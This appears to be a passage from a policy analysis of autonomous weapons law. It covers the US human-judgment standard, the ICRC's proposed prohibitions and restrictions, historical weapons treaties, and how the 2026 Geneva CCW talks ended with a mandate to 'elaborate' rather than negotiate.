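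The evidence is thin. The 2026 White House memorandum states that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but offers no data. Self-destruct mechanisms have performed poorly in the field. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid examined Israeli M85 cluster bomblets, which carry such a mechanism, and found that about a tenth had failed to explode, far more than in trials. Precise weapons can also hit the wrong target when the information behind a strike is bad. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

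No large field dataset compares autonomous weapons with soldiers on similar missions. Such a comparison would be difficult even with full access to military records, because armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, and a low casualty count might reflect the place rather than the machine. Researchers would need data on attacks against similar targets in similar surroundings, and on cases where the soldier or the weapon held fire.

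Without such data, both sides rely on individual cases and on the human errors that Heller emphasises. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. The case shows that a careful leader can be wrong and supports giving such a leader better information, but it can't show whether an autonomous weapon would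 have done better or worse.

### A standard without a minimum

Critics of the directive object that the word "appropriate" excludes nothing. The Arms Control Association writes that the standard "has lacked a clear definition". Launching a Harpy for ten minutes at an isolated radar and launching one for nine hours over a populated district involve very different amounts of human knowledge, but the directive sets no minimum. Three officials could reject the second use and their successors could accept it under the same wording.

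The United States replies, in another CCW paper of 2018, that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and setting. Requiring approval for each shot would make a Phalanx useless when its operator has only three seconds. The same paper warned that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. That fairly describes the 20-second approvals that "B." later reported from Gaza, and it is a good reason not to treat a person's approval as sufficient.

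This reply shows why a single level of control should not be required for all weapons, but it does not rule out a minimum. The ICRC's test, for example, would require whoever activates a weapon to be able to judge every reasonably foreseeable strike. A captain in empty waters could meet that requirement in advance for a whole afternoon, while a commander above a crowded town might be unable to meet it for ten minutes. The amount of supervision would still vary, but whoever activates the weapon would always need to know enough to make a lawful decision.

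The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write the human judgment standard and the review process into law, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Weapons would have to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, the intervention requirement might exclude a munition that searches beyond radio contact, which the directive permits. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing field data. But NOTUS noted that the draft did not spell out what human judgment would look like, so it would set minimum features for the weapon without specifying what its commander must know.

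Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias, was not especially worried about the rewrite. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law. Reliability alone does not make an attack lawful, since a weapon can hit exactly what its commander wanted and still cause excessive harm.

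### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not allow the military to use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Just Security dates the clash over fully autonomous weapons to February 2026. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which permits such weapons after review.

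The June memorandum is meant to prevent suppliers from enforcing limits of this kind on systems already in use. It orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year.

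The government has a serious argument, because commanders answer to elected leaders and military law and a company does not. A supplier that switched off a defensive system during an attack could get people killed. A company also cannot see the battlefield, so it is badly placed to judge whether a particular strike is proportionate. But the company's engineers may know better than anyone when a model fails, and because the department's reviews are closed to the public, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on how the armed forces use its model.

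The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes could strengthen the reviews, because a supplier could not quietly replace the version that officials had tested. But under the ban on disabling a system, engineers who discovered during a war that their model was failing to detect bystanders could warn the department but could not stop the weapon themselves.

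## The Red Cross proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit how long an autonomous weapon may search and over what area, which the US directive leaves to commanders. It first raised concerns about these weapons in 2011 and has urged states to agree on limits since 2015, but for years it left open whether the limits should be law or policy. On 12 May 2021 it recommended legal rules that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others (ICRC, 2021). This two-tier approach lies between the ban that Human Rights Watch sought in 2012 and the American reliance on existing law. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the aim as "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones.

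The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, of March 2024, contains a draft treaty definition of an autonomous weapon that closes part of the gap the Gaza strikes exposed. Human inputs that do not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets would not count as human intervention, so an army could not escape the treaty by adding an operator whose input has no such effect. The definition is harder to apply to an operator who could refuse a strike but never does, because a refusal would affect the outcome.

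### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

One prohibition covers weapons that their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under the 2024 wording, a user must know what will trigger the weapon and be able to predict and limit its effects in all normal or expected circumstances. This matters most for estimating harm, because a commander who does not know whether a delivery van will trigger a strike cannot say how many civilians the weapon is likely to kill. The ICRC regards such weapons as already unlawful, because customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It wants a treaty to make clear which weapons fall under that rule.

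It is unclear exactly which weapons the ban would cover. When the recommendations came out, Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if states took them up, the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". Machine learning is now the main difficulty. The ICRC sometimes singles out weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, but elsewhere its examples are certain swarms and any weapons that "incorporate machine learning". On the narrow reading, the ban would cover software that keeps learning in flight, while on the broad reading it could cover almost any autonomous weapon that recognises vehicles in a video image, even if its software stays fixed after testing.

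The ICRC also argues that nobody can know for certain how a complex swarm will behave, so a commander would have to rely on probabilities and could hardly anticipate the effects. But planners rely on probabilities for ordinary strikes too. The better test is whether anyone has measured those probabilities in conditions like those of the attack. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI supplier Anthropic, as saying in early 2026 that the largest AI models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. His judgment was about the models of that time and does not cover a simple radar seeker.

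### Weapons that target people

The other prohibition covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The draft wording applies to any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. Weapons aimed at tanks and warships would remain lawful, even when they have people inside.

The legal argument for this ban rests less on proportionality than on distinction and the protection of people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who wants to help the enemy loses that protection while doing so, and no sensor can detect the motive. States also have no single agreed signal of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender,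 while others treat it only as a wish to talk. A machine may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. The ICRC adds that swarms unable to recognise the wounded could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

A defender of these weapons can answer that artillery crews do not see white flags either, and the law does not ban shells. That reply is fair for a trench under bombardment but weaker for a drone that finds and follows one soldier, because the drone comes close enough for the soldier to surrender. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have been able to surrender to drones because a pilot was watching the video. If software could one day recognise surrender as reliably as that pilot, the legal argument against these weapons would be much weaker.

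The moral argument would remain. The ICRC holds that handing the decision to a machine process removes the chance that a person will show restraint and spare someone the law would allow them to kill. But this argument also applies to a tank crew killed because their vehicle matched a profile. The ICRC describes its concerns as "most acute" for weapons that target people directly, and contrasts those with weapons that target unmanned objects such as missiles, which leaves crewed vehicles somewhere between. A better, practical reason for treating tanks and infantry differently is that a tank is military equipment whoever is inside it, while a human shape does not reveal whether someone is a fighter.

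In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines, and it based its proposed ban partly on that practice. The practice was already fragile, because sentry guns at some borders and bases selected human targets by themselves and needed a person only to authorise firing. Companies were also offering versions that could fire without authorisation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons. The paper proposes adding the ban to the Geneva draft, which did not include one.

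### What each restriction makes easier

Autonomous weapons outside the two prohibitions would remain lawful within limits. Restricting them to military objectives by nature mainly helps ensure that an attack brings some military advantage. A commander activating the weapon can count on some advantage because destroying a tank or a military radar nearly always brings it, whereas destroying a bus that has dropped off its troops and returned to its route brings none. The amount remains uncertain, as Coble's two tanks showed. The limit also reduces mistakes. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon tuned to a type of enemy submarine, whereas a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. However, the limit would leave few permitted targets against an enemy who fights from pick-up trucks and ordinary houses.

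Limits on area and duration make the harm easier to estimate, as the example of the twenty radars showed, and help keep the assessment of military advantage current. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the commander has misjudged the situation, and requires a new decision before the weapon is used again. The ICRC proposes no figures for these limits, so states or their commanders would have to choose them.

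The strictest limit, like Zając's simplest proposal, confines autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. This largely avoids the problem of judging proportionality instead of solving it. An army that finds a launcher beside an occupied house must either leave the launcher alone or attack it with another kind of weapon, whose user still has to judge proportionality.

Even at sea, someone may have to do a little of the weighing that the proportionality rule requires. The ICRC's example of a place without civilians is the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fishing boat with five people aboard drifts close enough to a target for a strike to kill them all. The expected toll is 0.05 deaths (0.01 × 5), and someone has to decide whether a risk that small counts as the absence of civilians.

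The ICRC has also worded this limit in different ways. In 2021 it offered the absence of civilians as an example of a possible restriction. In its 2024 draft it asked for limits on place, time and situation, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". Its 2025 position paper makes the absence of civilians a requirement. Taken literally, the 2025 wording would forbid an air-defence battery protecting Abu Dhabi from firing in automatic mode, because there are always civilians below. It would therefore need an exception for intercepting missiles, which negotiators could add.

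Supervision with timely deactivation lets a person respond to changes after the weapon is activated. A supervisor who sees a queue form at a water truck, or learns that the brigade has already crossed the river elsewhere, can stop the weapon. It is the only limit that allows a new judgment of both harm and advantage while the weapon is searching. The ICRC would require supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that its user cannot switch off in time, perhaps because of jamming, would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup such as a battery that runs out. These devices shorten the period of danger but do not allow a new judgment, and the bomblets in Lebanon showed how often such mechanisms can fail.

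### Too strict or too permissive

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to Reuters (2026). In Geneva in 2025 and again in 2026, the United States also argued that existing law does not require proposed standards of human control, and that these standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The Americans were objecting to the wording on control, but their argument applies even more clearly to the ICRC's limits. If a Harpy destroys an enemy radar and wrecks an empty farm shed beside it, the attack may be proportionate, but the rule against using such weapons near civilian objects would still forbid it.

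The ICRC concedes that some of its proposals would strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL", and writes that a treaty should not merely restate the rules. It defends this by pointing out that states have often restricted weapons that were not always unlawful, when they thought the risks outweighed the military use. It adds that states disagree about what the present law requires of autonomous weapons, so agreed limits would bring certainty and spare manufacturers costly redesigns. These are good reasons why states may adopt stricter rules, but whether they should depends on how many civilians the limits would save and how many useful attacks they would prevent. There is little data on either.

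The ICRC also rejects the argument that machines will obey the law better than soldiers do. It says that people use both autonomous weapons and other weapons, so the right comparison is between strikes on targets that people specifically choose and strikes on targets they do not. This is fairer than comparing a robot with a soldier. But the ICRC then asserts, without measurements, that autonomous weapons can only make the effects of an attack harder to anticipate. That is plausible when a weapon spends a long time searching over a town, but not when a ship uses its Phalanx gun in empty waters, because the captain can foresee the effects quite well.

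Another objection is that treaties about particular technologies become outdated. The host of a military law blog, introducing Cox's *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes* (2021), warned that the technology might overcome the original concerns before states reached agreement. The ICRC's definition avoids part of this problem because it depends on what people do rather than on any particular technology. The warning applies more to the anti-personnel ban, because its legal justification depends partly on what sensors and software cannot yet recognise.

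Ban supporters have the opposite worry, that a treaty setting conditions for lawful use would make every weapon that meets them respectable. Article 36 (2019), a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, stressed that a ban on targeting people would not be enough on its own. In its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), the group called for that ban together with further prohibitions and obligations that would ensure meaningful human control. The ICRC replies that its limits would add to existing law rather than displace it, so a strike that met all of them could still be disproportionate. That answers the legal worry, though a manufacturer could still advertise a weapon as treaty-compliant. Without the treaty, however, it could sell the same weapon with fewer restrictions.

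### Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The ICRC relies heavily on earlier weapons treaties. Its closest comparison is with mines, the crudest autonomous weapons. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, much as the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off. States agreed to restrict landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could remain active. A large majority then decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, but anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

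This history supports the ICRC's separate treatment of people and objects. It is less encouraging for the proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons that would not be banned, because the 1996 restrictions on mines set similar limits on place, time and supervision, and depended on soldiers to maintain fences and keep watch in wartime.

The mine treaties also show a choice between strong rules and wide membership. The United States, Russia and China joined the 1996 protocol but not the 1997 ban. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims, so a treaty can save lives even if those three countries don't join. The ICRC also acknowledges that anti-personnel mines still exist because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

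That reluctance has since spread to members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although under its terms a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. The ICRC does not discuss these departures in its 2025 paper, but they suggest that a treaty without the major powers may hold where its members see little need for the weapon, and lose the members who feel most threatened by a neighbour outside it.

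The same three states have stayed out of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine, which are not members either, have both used these weapons in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. The ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions of this general kind as autonomous weapons. States therefore allowed some autonomous weapons because their sensors made them less likely to scatter explosives indiscriminately. The exception supports the ICRC's restrictions on targets and numbers, but it also shows that autonomy can sometimes reduce the danger to civilians.

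The ICRC's favourite example of a successful ban is the 1995 prohibition of blinding lasers, which the United States, Russia and China all joined. The ICRC attributes the result to acting before anyone had fielded the weapon. Armies also gave up little, because the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They kept their rangefinders and their lasers for use against equipment. Anti-personnel autonomous weapons are still rare enough for the comparison to be worth making, but a ban on them would require armies to give up much more, because attacking infantry matters far more to them than blinding soldiers.

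US and Russian opposition prevented agreement on a treaty mandate in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Months earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged willing states to negotiate even if others refused, and suggested a conference open to every state. The mine ban suggests that this route could produce clear rules fairly quickly, but that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out.

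### Whether states could enforce it

Autonomy is harder to prove than the presence of a mine, because the same drone may need a pilot's order one day and find its own targets the next. Inspectors would therefore learn very little about autonomy by counting drones. The ICRC observed that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets, and that making them fire autonomously might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

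The ICRC replies that verification should not hold up a treaty, since the CCW protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification provisions. The ICRC is right that law can influence states without inspections, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The ICRC would rely mainly on national measures, including criminal penalties, and possibly on reporting requirements.

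The proposal's two prohibitions would be easier to enforce than its restrictions on other weapons. The prohibitions cover development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use, so sales brochures, export records and captured weapons could reveal a violation. An anti-personnel mode would be illegal even if nobody had switched it on. An outsider could rarely tell whether a commander had limited a search to twenty minutes or whether a supervisor was watching. Records kept inside the weapon could show both, but only if the state released them.

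### What it would cost an army

The ICRC lists four advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons: speed, denying ground to an enemy without posting soldiers there, attacking when communications fail, and fielding larger numbers. Its proposal would preserve much of the speed advantage. Warships at sea could still use automatic guns, as could bases that can keep civilians away. Armies would lose autonomous guns that guard a border against infantry, but could keep guns that need a person's permission to fire.

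The proposal would still let a jammed drone finish an attack on a tank its pilot had chosen, which would preserve much of what Ukrainian crews are known to do now. It would restrict the next step, in which a drone that has lost its link searches for a tank by itself, to areas away from civilians.

The most serious loss could be in the number of attacks an army can make. Suppose a pilot needs five minutes to find and attack each target. Twenty pilots can then make at most 240 attacks an hour, however many drones they have, while the number of pilots would not limit drones that choose targets themselves. An army with few soldiers and many drones would lose most from a rule that requires a person for each strike near civilians. The ICRC answers that armies could still use new technology to make strikes more accurate. That is true, but greater accuracy would not make up for the shortage of pilots.

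The military disadvantage of accepting the limits also depends on which states join. A state that keeps to them while its enemy ignores them gives up part of its defence without gaining any restraint from the enemy. The 1868 declaration against exploding bullets dealt with this by binding its members only in wars among themselves. A similar clause would make an autonomous weapons treaty easier for Finland or Poland to accept. But if Russia did not join, the clause would also lift the limits in a war with Russia, when civilians near the front would need them most.

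## The text negotiated in Geneva and the decision of November 2026

The ICRC put its proposals to the 128 parties to the CCW, which decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a detailed text about autonomous weapons, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

### From guiding principles to a draft

CCW states first took up the subject in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible, that IHL applies fully to such weapons, and that people and machines may interact in different ways at different stages of a weapon's life. States still had no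 common definition of autonomous weapons, and Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, thought this had hampered the talks.

In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The elements could therefore become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or go unused. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. He told a preparatory meeting that the group had met formally for thirty days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

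The group also faced outside pressure. Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended a binding treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that armed forces must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and welcomed the group's work. The Assembly votes by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the chair was saying states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline.

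UNODA lists a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted on 4 September. The paragraph numbers changed as the chair deleted text. The measures for exercising control were in paragraph 38 of the July draft, paragraph 37 on 3 September and paragraph 36 on the afternoon of 4 September. Paragraph numbers cited in papers written before the session, such as the ICRC's August paper, therefore do not match the final report.

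### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under paragraph 25 of the final report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and cause loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Hours before the group adopted the report, the chair read out an interpretation of this paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, but not one that attacks a "specific group of targets" that the attackers themselves determined, for example by identifying a particular formation. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction, so the definition covers a Harpy but not a drone that can only finish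 an attack its pilot began. A drone that can also search for its own targets is harder to classify, because the test is capability and the same drone may fly with a chosen target one day and without one the next.

Sari, who had analysed the Harpy's targeting, criticised the draft's wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Earlier drafts had required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". This excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third unit fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could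 then say in advance what belongs to the weapon. The word "capable" widens the definition further, since equipment that might feed information to an autonomous weapon could count as part of it and need a legal review.

This matters for proportionality because the estimate of civilian harm is often made outside the munition. If software like Lavender passed its targets straight to an autonomous weapon, a wide definition would cover that software and its errors. But token human approvals like those reported from Gaza would still exclude a weapon from paragraph 25, because the paragraph omits the ICRC's condition that human intervention must make a material difference.

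### What the text prohibits

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians. These prohibitions mostly repeated existing law, as Human Rights Watch rightly said. The most useful prohibition covered weapons that, "in the circumstances of their use", have effects in an attack that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under that wording, a commander who could anticipate and limit a munition's effects over a desert but not over a town could use it only over the desert.

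According to Digital Watch, an earlier draft, from November 2024, prohibited weapons that lacked context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the draft no longer prohibited weapons on that ground, and instead described such judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that use and effects comply with the law. The prohibition would have made an uncontrolled weapon unlawful regardless of what it hit. If control is only a means of complying with the law, a government can argue that its weapon complies in another way.

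Nothing in the chair's account of the last revisions suggests that the group restored the older prohibition or added the ban on targeting people that the ICRC (2026) had requested in August. Instead, the chair announced on 3 September that a paragraph of the December version had been deleted, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The remaining text dealt with use, which is harder for outsiders to check.

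Even the strictest clauses create no new duties. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record on 4 September that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard.

### When a person has to judge

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a compromise between states that wanted people to control these weapons and states that feared having to supervise them constantly. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) noted "growing convergence" around it. The phrase did not settle when a person has to act. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations in 2025 whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target,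 or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

A second transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that states argued over this until the last week. The chair had reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment" and moved the context into a separate paragraph. The proposed text allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with IHL.

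Norway objected that the text seemed to make a judgment before activation sufficient in every case. It said such a judgment is sometimes enough, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan warned that the determination could replace control. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. It argued that a commander could satisfy the text by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards.

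Israel objected to the same words from the opposite side. It denied that IHL requires a human determination at all, and wanted the text to specify the lawful outcome instead of the process for reaching it. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. This is the old disagreement about whether the law regulates only effects, and choosing a different adjective was unlikely to resolve it.

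Ireland proposed that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway answered that the wording would require only that someone be able to apply the result to the weapon whenever the law requires a judgment, not that anyone control it constantly. That is a good answer for the captain who switches on a Phalanx in empty waters, since no second judgment is needed while the waters stay empty. The requirement would be much more demanding for a munition searching a populated district without a radio link.

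The ICRC took a middle position. It said that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

States also disagreed about the order of the words "judgment" and "control". Israel feared that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, implied continuous supervision. Britain supported putting "control" first, partly because people do not exercise all the controls on a weapon at the time of use. Pakistan thought that "control" without "human" before it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself, when only people set its area, duration and targets. Norway called the change "a major concession" but would accept it if the rest of the package preserved the substance.

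The adopted report treats control and human judgment as necessary for complying with the law. Italy told the preparatory meeting the following week that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. A judgment before activation can therefore be enough, and the report does not require another during every operation. It does not remove any duty a state already has to reassess, cancel or suspend an operation.

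Suppose a commander launches a munition at noon to spend six hours hunting for rocket launchers that threaten a river crossing. At two o'clock the brigade crosses elsewhere, so destroying a launcher now offers much less military advantage. Under Norway's version, the commander would have needed either a way to apply the new judgment to the weapon or a mission short enough not to need one. Under the looser reading, the decision at noon was indirect control, and the commander has complied with the text. The duty to cancel the attack still applies, but nobody can carry it out if the munition is out of reach.

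### Limits and predictability

If most of the judgment happens before activation, the limits on the mission determine how good that judgment can be. The December draft listed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It also listed timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction, and restricting use to military objects within a defined perimeter.

In the final week the chair proposed removing the limit on the number of engagements from the list of measures, arguing that "scale of operation" already covered it. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria were among those who wanted it back, and Norway pointed out that a cap forces somebody to authorise the weapon again. The ICRC also wanted to restore the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. Delegations disagreed about whether all the measures on the list were required. Canada and Israel saw them as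 options to choose from according to the circumstances. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, and pointed out that they were already worded in general terms, since none sets a figure for area or time. The chair's introductory sentence made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever", but it leaves unclear whether a commander must set a limit on a nine-hour search.

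In January, Human Rights Watch complained that the chair had deleted a passage on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects. Disputed terms of this kind were back in the text by September, and on 3 September the chair added an explanation of what they meant, but they were gone the next day. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable and reliable" removed during the last 15 hours. Austria publicly confirmed part of this when it told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, though it did not name the delegations. Human Rights Watch said that ethical considerations and references to design and development were also lost.

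One requirement on understanding remained, but the chair weakened it in September because understanding is hard to guarantee. The December draft required states to ensure that users understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects. The September wording requires only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". An engineer's ability to explain the weapon might satisfy this, even if the officer who launches it does not know how its sensor will respond to a delivery van.

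| Point | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft and the chair's revisions | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and components "functionally integrated" | Wording under revision until the last week | Components "operating together" |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain | In the July draft, deleted on 3 September | Removed |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Order reversed, context moved to a separate paragraph | Control and human judgment, direct or indirect |
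| Predictability | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" | Disputed terms kept, with an explanation | "Predictable and reliable" removed, effects must be understandable |
| Weapon changing its own mission limits | Not significantly, without human intervention | Not unless a person carries out or authorises the change | Removed |

The clause on mission parameters, in the last row, deserves more attention than it has received. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted the clause. A week later, France listed that limit among the elements missing from the report, along with legal reviews of modified systems. The clause matters for proportionality because a commander can judge in advance only the mission they have set. If the weapon can enlarge its search area or add a type of target by itself, that judgment no longer covers what the weapon does.

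### Where governments stood before the conference

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia welcomed the report but opposed any new restrictions. It considered existing law fully applicable and saw "no convincing arguments" for more. It supported human control, as long as each state decides its form. The United States praised the new definition and the paragraphs on control. It asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

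In a short statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but neither demanded nor rejected a treaty. India wanted the conference to endorse the elements and give the group enough time to continue deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel negotiations elsewhere. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and had broad support but, like China, did not call for a treaty.

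Israel had told the experts that current international humanitarian law is sufficient for weapons with autonomous functions. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty in November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty, which they wanted states to negotiate within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle any of the questions the experts had left open. Switzerland favoured a legally binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments.

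Support for negotiations was broad and apparently growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, including 66 CCW parties, just over half the membership. Midway through the conference it counted 98 states, which Jurist described as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument. The two figures are not quite comparable, and neither level of support could have decided the matter under the consensus rule.

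### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and Løvold clearly favours one, but the account is specific about the sequence of drafts and matches other reports on the outcome.

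A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the term "framework protocol" appeared, but few delegates seemed to know what it meant. That night, the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

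The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reports that the United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections.

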